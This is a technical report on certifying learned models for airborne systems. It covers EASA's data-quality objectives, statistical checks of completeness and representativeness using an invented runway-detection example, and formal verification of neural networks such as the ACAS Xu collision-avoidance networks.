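# Statistical checks of data representativeness and quality in the certification of learned models

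## Learned models, certification and representative data

In certification, an authority examines the evidence that a product is safe and, if the evidence is good enough, approves the product for a stated use. In aviation, the applicant, usually a manufacturer, has to show that an aircraft or piece of equipment meets the applicable regulations. Manufacturers now want to put learned models into aircraft equipment. A learned model is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters a training algorithm has fitted to data. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists proposed uses that include spotting debris on runways, transcribing air traffic control speech, predicting trajectories and guiding landings. The evidence that authorities accept for ordinary software does not carry over to learned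 models, and much of what can replace it is statistical evidence about data.

### How authorities approve conventional software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for developing and checking a program, but no numerical failure rate. The safety assessment first assigns the software a level based on the worst consequence of its failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). Levels closer to A have more objectives.

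These objectives centre on a chain from requirements to code to tests. Suppose the system is required to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers refine this into low-level requirements, a programmer writes a branch that compares the height with 500 and checks the gear, and a tester derives cases from the requirement (499 feet with the gear up, 501 feet with the gear up, 499 feet with the gear down). Records link each requirement to its code and tests in both directions, so an assessor can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

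A further check, structural coverage, uses a tool to record which parts of the program execute during the requirement-based tests. The weakest measure requires every statement to run, and a stronger one requires every decision to come out both true and false. The strongest, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition inside a decision (here the height and the gear position) changes the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

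### Why the chain breaks for learned models

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains that machine learning algorithms infer the intended behaviour from data, whereas engineers would otherwise specify and program it. The behaviour then resides in the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. There may be millions of weights, and nobody can identify which ones implement a given requirement or trace a given weight back to a requirement.

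Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it no longer shows how thoroughly the software has been tested. The network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions in a fixed order, and it runs in much the same way whatever the image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input exercised 100% of a network's code. A test suite of one image could therefore achieve full coverage while leaving almost all of the network's behaviour unexamined.

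A network could be treated as ordinary code with a large table of settings, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item. The applicant would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the table's contents. This is practical for a short configuration file, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

They do solve this problem for software of level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, by treating the trained model as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the missing traces do not matter. The argument is sound, but it depends on how little the standard requires at that level. At levels A to C the objectives apply, so the missing traces are a problem again.

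Engineers can still write, trace and test ordinary requirements for the system as a whole, such as how accurately a landing aid must report the aircraft's position. But they cannot specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a runway. For the same reason, formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model has some property for every input in a region, often lacks a property to prove. The examples in the data take the place of the missing specification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws this conclusion in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning applications, published in March 2024. The paper keeps requirement-based assurance for the whole system and adds "learning assurance" for the parts that training produces. The applicant has to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model performs adequately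 on inputs it has never met, so much of the scrutiny shifts to the data.

### A camera system that finds runways

One case in EASA's paper is a visual landing system by the company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, a neural network locates the runway in each image, and conventional software turns the result into guidance on the pilot's display. The system is for small aircraft flying by day in good weather. EASA assumes that it can contribute to failure conditions up to "hazardous", the category just below catastrophic, so the level D argument would not be enough for it.

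A simplified system of this kind will serve as the running example. Its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the model is approved to work, has four parameters, with invented ranges:

- distance to the start of the runway, from 500 metres to 6 kilometres
- visibility, from 5 to 50 kilometres
- sun angle, from the horizon to 65 degrees above it
- lateral angle, up to 3 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline

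Besides the range of each parameter, the ODD needs to describe how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a pilot cannot see a runway 6 kilometres away when visibility is 5 kilometres, so the ODD needs a rule that distance may not exceed visibility. EASA's definition allows for such dependencies and includes the parameters' distributions as well as their ranges.

Real descriptions are longer. For Daedalean's system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance, time of day and weather, as well as brightness and contrast, which depend on the camera. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a related runway detection task in which six parameters define a cone of realistic approaches. Its ODD also includes conditions that are not ranges, requiring the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway and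 the view of that runway to be unobstructed. The definition also accounts for what the image generator can produce. An ODD restricted to suit the available data is easier to cover, but the approval then applies only within that ODD.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their images into three sets. The training algorithm fits the weights to the training data. The developers use the validation data to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. (Elsewhere in aviation engineering, "validation" means checking that the requirements are the right ones.) They use the test data to assess the finished model, and this assessment is fair only if the test data were not used to produce the model.

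The test measures the failure rate, which is the probability that the model's output violates its requirement on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For the runway system, the requirement might be that each corner of the runway in the output lies within five pixels of its true position. A failure can occur without any equipment fault, because the network can run exactly as programmed and still place the runway on a nearby road. The failure rate is per input, while aircraft safety assessment usually uses rates per flight hour. Converting one into the other takes further assumptions, because successive images from one approach look alike and tend to fail together.

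A model's failure rate is defined only for a stated distribution of inputs. The model has one failure rate at noon on clear days and another on hazy evenings, and its overall rate depends on how often each condition occurs.

### Complete data and representative data

A data set is complete when every required condition, or combination of conditions, occurs in it at least as often as required. It is representative when the conditions occur in the proportions given by the target distribution, which is the probability distribution over the ODD that the data set is supposed to follow. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, where completeness concerns whether the data span the combinations of ODD parameters and representativeness concerns whether they follow the prescribed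 distribution.

Neither property implies the other. The invented table below divides the runway system's conditions by two of its parameters, visibility and sun elevation. Visibility is good at 10 kilometres or more and reduced below that. The sun is high at 15 degrees or more and low below that. Suppose the applicant must have at least 30 test images for each combination.

| Conditions | Target distribution | Images in set A | Images in set B | Model's failure rate |
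|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good visibility, high sun | 75% | 250 | 750 | 1% |
| Good visibility, low sun | 20% | 250 | 200 | 2% |
| Reduced visibility, high sun | 4% | 250 | 40 | 5% |
| Reduced visibility, low sun | 1% | 250 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.55% |

Set A is complete but unrepresentative. Set B is representative, but it has only 10 images for reduced visibility with a low sun, so it is incomplete.

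The failure rate in the bottom row is the average of the four rates, weighted by the target distribution: 0.75 × 1% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.04 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.55%. On set A the model would fail on about 7% of the images, more than four times that rate, because a quarter of them come from a combination that makes up only 1% of approach images. An applicant who knows the target distribution can correct for this by weighting the four results, provided the images within each combination are typical of it.

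Set B gives about the right overall figure but may miss the model's worst weakness. If the model fails on one in five images of the rare kind, it still has a chance of about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power) of getting all 10 right, assuming the images are independent. Adding 20 images of the rare kind would make set B complete but would raise their share from 1% to almost 3%. To include 30 of them and keep the proportions, the applicant would need 3,000 images in all. With four parameters and finer divisions, the rarest combinations become much rarer than 1% and the required total grows, so an applicant may well prefer separate test sets for the two purposes, or a single set with weights.

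### What "representative" has meant

The word has a long and untidy history. Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical office, argued before the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that a survey need not count everybody. According to *The First Controversy*, an account on the website of Statistics Canada, he held that a part of the population would do if the investigator chose it carefully enough to reflect the whole in miniature, and he called this his "representative method". By the time Kruskal and Mosteller (1979), in *Representative sampling*, began a series of four papers on the phrase, it had acquired several other meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, summarise the six that the two statisticians found. Applied to a set of runway images, "representative" could mean any of the following:

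- The supplier vouches for the images and gives no reason.
- Nothing in the way the supplier collected them favoured some approaches over others.
- They are a miniature of all approaches, with each condition in its true proportion.
- They show typical or ideal approaches.
- They cover the variety of approaches, with at least one image from each relevant group.
- The author will explain the sampling method later, and the word means whatever that explanation supports.

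Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce these to three measurable concepts: reflection (the miniature), coverage, and representatives (typical cases). They also counted how the idea was used in papers that introduced new data sets at two conferences in 2021. At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, 66 of 108 such papers relied on coverage and 15 on the miniature. At ICCV, a computer vision conference, 27 of 32 relied on coverage and 10 on the miniature. A paper could count under several headings, and ten of the NeurIPS papers made a bare assertion. Papers about benchmarks are not certification files, but the counts suggest that a developer with a machine learning background who calls a data set representative may well mean that it is varied, which an assessor would call a claim of completeness.

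From here on, this report uses "representativeness" only in the miniature sense, and always relative to a target distribution. Coverage in the sense of variety falls under completeness. EASA's definition differs slightly because it compares the data with the inputs of the actual application. The distribution of those inputs in use is the operational distribution, which the applicant can only estimate before the system enters service. A test set may follow its target distribution perfectly while the target is wrong, for instance because it doesn't reflect that customers fly mostly at dusk.

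Random collection, the second meaning in the list, also differs from matching proportions. An applicant could pick images by hand until the counts for distance, visibility, sun and lateral angle all matched the target, and every image might still come from the same two airports. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that unnoticed selective influences of this sort carry a serious risk of bias. They also remark that it is easier to dismiss a sample as unrepresentative than to prove that it is representative. A mismatch on one parameter is enough to refute the claim, but a sample that matches on all four could still differ from the target in some property that nobody recorded.

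### Three separate questions for the assessor

Determining whether the data are sound requires inspecting the records and labels and tracing the history of the data sets. Agreement with the target distribution, however close, cannot replace these checks. In Daedalean's case, people marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and a wrong mark makes a correct output count as a failure or a wrong output count as a success. A sun angle recorded in radians in a column of degrees can pass as an ordinary value. Test images from a runway that also appears in the training data may make the model seem more accurate than it is.

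To check whether the data match and cover the conditions of use, the assessor compares distributions and counts combinations, as in the table. This check does not involve the model, so set A and set B would have the same merits and defects even if nobody had trained a network yet.

Testing whether the model works on the test images is the first step that uses its outputs. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about images the model has not seen, so the applicant has to use the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence level. How low that bound must be depends on what happens to the aircraft when the system gets the runway's position wrong.

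## What regulators and standards ask of the data

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 is the most detailed published account in Europe of what an applicant should show about data. The paper is guidance. EASA has also proposed rules on the subject but had not adopted any by September 2026, and the data provision of the EU's AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. In the concept paper, EASA asks for complete and representative data but does not specify how complete or how representative, so the applicant has to propose the numbers and defend them.

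### How the concept paper works

The paper consists mainly of labelled objectives for the applicant to meet. Objectives whose labels start with DA cover planning and requirements, those with DM cover data management, and those with LM cover the learning process. For many objectives, EASA describes an "anticipated means of compliance", a method it expects to accept.

In the foreword, EASA writes that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and does not guarantee approval to applicants who follow it. However, the agency can apply the material to a particular project through a certification review item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle how to handle a matter that existing rules leave open. A manufacturer of a runway detection system should therefore expect questions based on these objectives, even though no law requires it to meet them.

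### Data requirements come first: DA-04

Under DA-04 the applicant writes data quality requirements for everything used in training, testing and verification. They have to cover at least the following:

- the relevance of the data to the intended use
- the origin of the data, and every operation on them up to their final use
- the annotation process (for the runway system, how people mark the four corners)
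- format, accuracy and resolution
- protection against corruption in storage, processing and transmission
- completeness and representativeness
- the level of independence between the training, validation and test sets

EASA expects these requirements for each type of data that represents an ODD parameter. For the sun angle, the applicant might state that software computes it in degrees from the time and position of each image, with an error of at most half a degree. EASA starts from ED-76A, an existing standard for processing aeronautical data, and adds what learned models need. One requirement it keeps from ED-76A is timeliness, the confidence that the data still apply during the period of use. Images taken before an airport changed its runway lighting could fail to meet this requirement.

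The requirements may be stricter where a failure would have worse consequences. EASA gives the example of independence between datasets. A low-criticality application might be allowed some ratio of shared data between the test set and the other two sets, though the paper does not specify the ratio.

Some of these requirements will not follow from any requirement on the aircraft system. For instance, nothing in a landing aid's specification implies the minimum of 30 test images per combination in the earlier example. EASA calls these derived requirements, and wants the applicant to validate them and pass them to the safety assessment. The applicant's choice of threshold should therefore be reviewed by people who know what happens when the system fails.

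### Checking the data: DM-07

Under DM-07, the applicant should verify the data against these requirements throughout data management. EASA lists means of compliance for completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence, and says the list is not exhaustive.

The means for representativeness, DM-07-2, is a check that the data have been sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently" from the input space. As the words in brackets make clear, EASA uses "uniformly" to mean that the data follow the right distribution, not that every condition has the same number of images. The samples must also be independent, which 1,000 successive frames from a few approaches would not be.

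EASA names three tests as examples for parameters such as altitude and time of day, and for simple image features such as brightness. A Z-test compares an average or a proportion with its expected value. A chi-square test compares the counts in a set of bins with the counts expected under the target distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of values at or below each point.

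EASA does not set a significance level, a minimum sample size or a tolerated deviation for any of them. Suppose that 21% of the runway images should have a low sun, as in the earlier table, and that 237 of 1,000 independently sampled images do. If the target were correct, a deviation at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. The data set therefore fails a Z-test at the 5% level but passes at the 1% level, and both levels are common in statistics.

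EASA asks the applicant to determine the requirements for selecting and verifying a technique first, rather than justify the choice afterwards. This is meant to prevent practices such as running several tests at several levels and reporting the one that passed. An assessor can check the order by comparing the dates of the test plan and the results.

What the tests compare is also partly open to interpretation. Stefani and colleagues apply DM-07-2 to one ODD parameter at a time, checking each against its own prescribed distribution. This is practical but weaker than EASA's wording, which refers to sampling from the whole input space. In the earlier table, 5% of approaches have reduced visibility and 21% have a low sun. A data set could match both figures exactly yet contain no image with both reduced visibility and a low sun, the combination in which the invented model failed most often.

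EASA concedes that even well-chosen parameters may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can codify every possible background. It suggests, among other things, a "distribution discriminator", an idea from a 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean. This function takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The method needs no labels, which makes it easier to try. But the applicant decides which probabilities count as high or low, and also chooses the data sets from outside the distribution that the discriminator should reject. A discriminator that rejects photographs of city streets may still accept images of runways under snow.

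For completeness (DM-07-1), EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes (hypercubes), with the ODD parameters as dimensions, and counting the data points in each. It does not give a minimum count. It says the assessment is case by case and needs several methods and usually extensive expert judgement, partly because reliable information about how often things occur in the ODD is hard to get.

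Under DM-07-5, the test set for a safety-related application should be independent of the training and validation sets, with no data points in common. EASA also prefers real test data where possible, supplemented by synthetic data, for example at the edge of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres that the aircraft is built for). It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing high-fidelity model and can be tested on data from it.

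"No common data point" is easy to satisfy if a data point is one image. An applicant could put the odd-numbered frames of an approach in the training set and the even-numbered frames in the test set, and the two sets would share no image. The independent sampling required by DM-07-2 counts against such a split, but EASA does not say under either heading whether to separate the sets by frame, flight, runway or airport. Separation by airport seems the natural choice for a system meant to work at airports absent from its training data.

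### Closing the file: DM-08 and LM-16

DM-08 and LM-16 belong to a stage that EASA calls "verification of verification", in which the applicant confirms that the earlier checks were adequate. Under DM-08, which concerns the data, the applicant verifies that the input space was correctly identified, reassesses the ODD, and confirms that all three data sets comply with their requirements. The applicant also shows that the test set covers the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA does not specify that level.

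Reassessing the ODD can reveal a parameter that nobody recorded. For example, if glare from wet tarmac causes errors in the runway model, the applicant would have to add wetness to the ODD and probably collect more images. EASA notes that the reassessment can start early but can finish only after verification of the inference model, which is the converted version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

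Under LM-16, which concerns the trained model, the applicant confirms that the verification procedures and their results are correct and that each requirement has been covered by a verification method. The performance evaluation must cover "all pairs of ODD parameters", and the stability check (whether small disturbances of the input disrupt the output) must cover the whole ODD.

The runway system's four parameters form six pairs. If the applicant divides each parameter into five bins, covering every pair requires filling 150 cells, minus the impossible ones, compared with 625 for covering all four parameters together. EASA prescribes neither the bins nor the number of images per cell. Covering pairs is feasible, but it could miss a weakness that appears only when long range, haze and a low sun combine.

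Researchers have sometimes taken these objectives to be stricter than they are. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) cites DM-08 and LM-16 among the objectives behind a requirement for evidence that "no safety gaps exist within the ODD". Neither objective contains that wording, and EASA's text gives the hypercubes mentioned in the paper only as an example. The paper is right that providing evidence of completeness becomes a significant engineering problem once the ODD has many dimensions.

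### What the MLEAP project found

When EASA issued the concept paper, it expected the research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to provide further methods and criteria for how and when to use them. Airbus Protect, the French metrology and testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), appeared in May, two months after the concept paper.

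The team worked on three aviation uses. The first was transcribing air traffic controllers' speech in a range of accents, including French and Chinese, with a target word error rate of 10%. The second was detecting lightning damage and dents in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a neural network has to reproduce existing lookup tables.

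The consortium first identified more than fifteen factors that influence the assessment of completeness and representativeness. It sorted them into development processes, technical requirements that shape the ODD, and other data quality requirements. It used the factors to organise more than 80 references, both academic methods and industrial tools, and then drew up a selection grid of the methods it considered applicable within the project. The experiments began with toy data sets, to learn the tools and check that they were implemented correctly. They then moved to larger data sets that the experimenters knew well, and finally to the three aviation uses.

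The results were useful, but most of the methods had been designed for other purposes and gave little direct, quantifiable information about completeness or representativeness. The consortium had hoped to find tools that isolate each influence factor, but none could isolate even a subset of them. The methods remained "fuzzy", in the report's word, and experts had to analyze their output rigorously. Work on tabular data and images produced results, but work on speech embeddings (numerical summaries of recordings) yielded nothing helpful. The consortium found no method that was sufficient alone, but it calls the overall outcome encouraging because it had to dismiss few of them.

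The selection grid can therefore help an applicant choose methods, but not decide whether a data set passes. The consortium describes this work as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and the report does not bind EASA. A defensible threshold would be hard to set for outputs that experts still have to interpret, which may be partly why the concept paper has none.

The consortium also recommends using the trained model's behaviour to find where the data need adjusting, after developers have used the ODD to decide what to collect initially. This is sensible for training data but risky for test data. EASA warns that changing the data or the learning settings after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new independent one.

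### Binding law: Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test sets of high-risk AI systems trained on data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The sets must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the geographical and functional setting. Like EASA, the legislators set no numerical thresholds.

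Under Article 10, a combination of data sets may have the required characteristics even if an individual set does not, whereas EASA asks for attention to the completeness and representativeness of each of the three sets. This difference matters most for the test set, because the model's failure rate is measured on that set alone.

The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that cites the EU's AI Act service desk, gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to aircraft. The Act leaves civil aviation to its own legislation, which Article 108 amends so that rule-makers must take the high-risk requirements into account in future aviation rules on AI, which applicants will then have to follow.

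### Proposed rules and the standard in preparation

EASA published the first of these proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 10. The NPA differs from the concept paper mainly in its legal character, since it is draft regulatory material that the agency could adopt, while the paper explores what rules might require.

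The proposal is similar in scope to the 2024 paper. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers data-driven systems at EASA's Level 1, where AI assists a person, and Level 2, where AI and a person work as a team. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology and separate from the existing regulations. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped write the requirements included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Thales and Amazon. The FAA's participation may help keep American and European expectations close, though it does not commit the agency to anything.

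AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described the notice of proposed amendment (NPA) as the first part of a two-stage proposal. The second NPA, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The rulemaking task's terms of reference list the regulations that EASA may amend, including those for aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes, along with the related certification specifications. For a runway detection system, this second stage would connect the general requirements to the rules for approving the aircraft.

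Neither stage was complete in September 2026. Comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's report from the agency's AI conference, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The second proposal had not yet been published either. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027, so the wording could well change before anyone has to comply with it.

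The concept paper is also changing. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, dates Proposed Issue 03 to 3 June 2026. The consultation ended on 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Issue 02 already covered networks that learn from labelled images and assist a pilot. Proposed Issue 03 is draft guidance, so it carries less weight than the NPA.

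An industry standard is meant to add engineering detail. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and its American counterpart SAE is writing the standard, which is numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. EASA expects to refine its means of compliance for DA-04 in line with this work. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint from June, lists ED-324 as in development with a target of December 2026. Once published, the standard would become an accepted route to approval only if an authority recognised it, as EASA did with DO-178C for conventional software.

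### Standards outside aviation

ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 defines measures for characteristics such as completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness, and Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. The series provides terms and calculation methods, but the organisation using it has to choose the target values. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

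ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It treats a data set much as engineers treat a component, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and includes an analysis of how shortcomings in the data could lead to unsafe behaviour. That analysis would be useful in aviation too, because it gives a reason for demanding more images of some conditions than of others, which a count of data points per hypercube does not.

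The table sets EASA's objectives beside Article 10.

| Requirement and status | Evidence expected | Left to the applicant's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 (guidance) | Written data quality requirements, validated and passed to the safety assessment | The values, such as label accuracy and minimum counts |
| DM-07-2 (guidance) | Comparison of the data with the target distribution, by a technique chosen against requirements set beforehand | The test, significance level, sample size and tolerated deviation |
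| DM-07-5 (guidance) | Proof that the test set shares no data point with the other sets | Whether to separate by frame, flight, runway or airport |
| DM-08 (guidance) | Reassessed ODD, and a test set that covers all of it | The "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness |
| LM-16 (guidance) | Performance results for all pairs of ODD parameters, and stability results across the whole ODD | The bins and the number of images in each |
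| AI Act, Article 10 (binding law, not directly applicable to aircraft) | Relevant and representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | What counts as "sufficiently representative" |

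## What formal verification can prove, and where it stops scaling

EASA leaves applicants to choose and defend their own sample sizes, bins and tolerated deviations, none of which a formal proof needs. If an applicant proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region, the failure rate there is zero whatever the distribution of the inputs, so the test data for that region need not be representative. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks with a handful of numerical inputs. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the computation may take too long, and nobody can write down the property to be proved.

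### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is:

For every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

For a collision avoidance network, X might contain all encounters in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and Y all outputs other than "clear of conflict". Verification tools usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Finding one refutes the claim, and showing that none exists proves it. A tool is sound if its answers are always right, and complete if it always proves or refutes the claim given enough time. An incomplete tool may also return "unknown".

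### Exact search over phases

Most work on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it passes on a positive number unchanged (the active phase) and replaces a negative one with zero (the inactive phase). Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function. If linear inequalities describe X and Y, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then determine whether any input that produces those phases gives an unacceptable output.

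Verification is difficult because a network with n units has up to 2^n phase patterns, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Many of these patterns can never occur, and a good algorithm rules out large groups of them at once. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method of linear programming to let a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent during the search. Their algorithm repairs these mismatches one by one and splits a unit into its two phases only after repairing it five times. They found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the phases of the rest.

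Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems within the limit of four hours each, while the best general-purpose solver in the comparison solved three.

### Bounding the output

Another approach is to compute a range that contains every possible output. If that range lies inside Y, the claim is true. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. It is very fast, but the ranges are often much too wide because the method ignores how the values depend on each other.

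Suppose that x lies in [0, 1] and a network computes ReLU(x) in two separate units, then subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 0 and 1, so its bounds on the difference are 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the excess can grow from layer to layer.

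Linear bound propagation reduces the problem by keeping the bounds as functions of x. On [0, 1] both units are active and equal to x, so it gives the exact difference, x − x = 0. If x may range over [−1, 1], the phases are no longer fixed, and each unit is bounded between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by symmetry, at least −1/2. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but still not exact.

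Splitting the problem by whether the first unit is active removes the remaining error. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit is active too and the difference is 0. If the first is inactive, both units output 0. Two cases are enough, although two units have four combinations of active and inactive in principle. This method is called branch and bound. Tools that use it compute bounds, split a unit wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual competition combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

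### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear inequalities. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The checking is easy here, since it only requires running the network on the proposed counterexample. To show that the search is hard, the researchers translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with the terms q1, q2 and q3:

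y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

Each clause gives 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds these values over n clauses, so its output equals n exactly when all the clauses are satisfied. Additional units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

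It follows that no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. But the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them within a time limit of about 100 seconds each. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast incomplete methods such as interval arithmetic, which may fail to reach an answer.

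A counterexample is easier for an assessor to check than a proof, because it is a single input that anyone can test, while a proof may rest on millions of cases inside a tool.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known success is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones that the MLEAP project also studied. Its logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Developers trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

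Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, so the 2 × 10^90 patterns mentioned above are its theoretical maximum. The outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

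Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. As Katz and colleagues point out, this cannot rule out a wrong advisory somewhere between the simulated points. They wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them, with mixed results:

- If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. They proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computation, and ran out of time on the other four.
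- If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". They proved two versions of this, each for 42 networks.
- Four properties of individual networks also held. One was that the advisory is "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.
- One property of a single network was false. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.
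- Another single-network property remained undecided.
- "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory for a distant, slower aircraft. This failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

In the last case the property itself was wrong, so even engineers who can write a specification may get it wrong. An applicant who proves such properties still has to justify them.

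Verification works here because five physical quantities describe the whole input, and engineers can say which advisory they expect in a given range. The lookup table also provides a reference for the correct output, but the ten properties cover only part of what it prescribes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal methods have given strong guarantees for selected properties of this kind, but not for full agreement with the table over a complete grid of inputs. The proofs also do not establish that following the advisories avoids a collision, which depends in part on how the aircraft move afterwards.

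### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The 2017 run times are now mainly of historical interest. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which use the same ten properties, within 116 seconds per problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the proofs. Splitting was essential to this result. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved just under half of the problems.

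The competition has grown as well. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on seven benchmarks.

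| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for advisories over ranges of five inputs | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of 30 numbers | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity and output ranges | About 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 62 |
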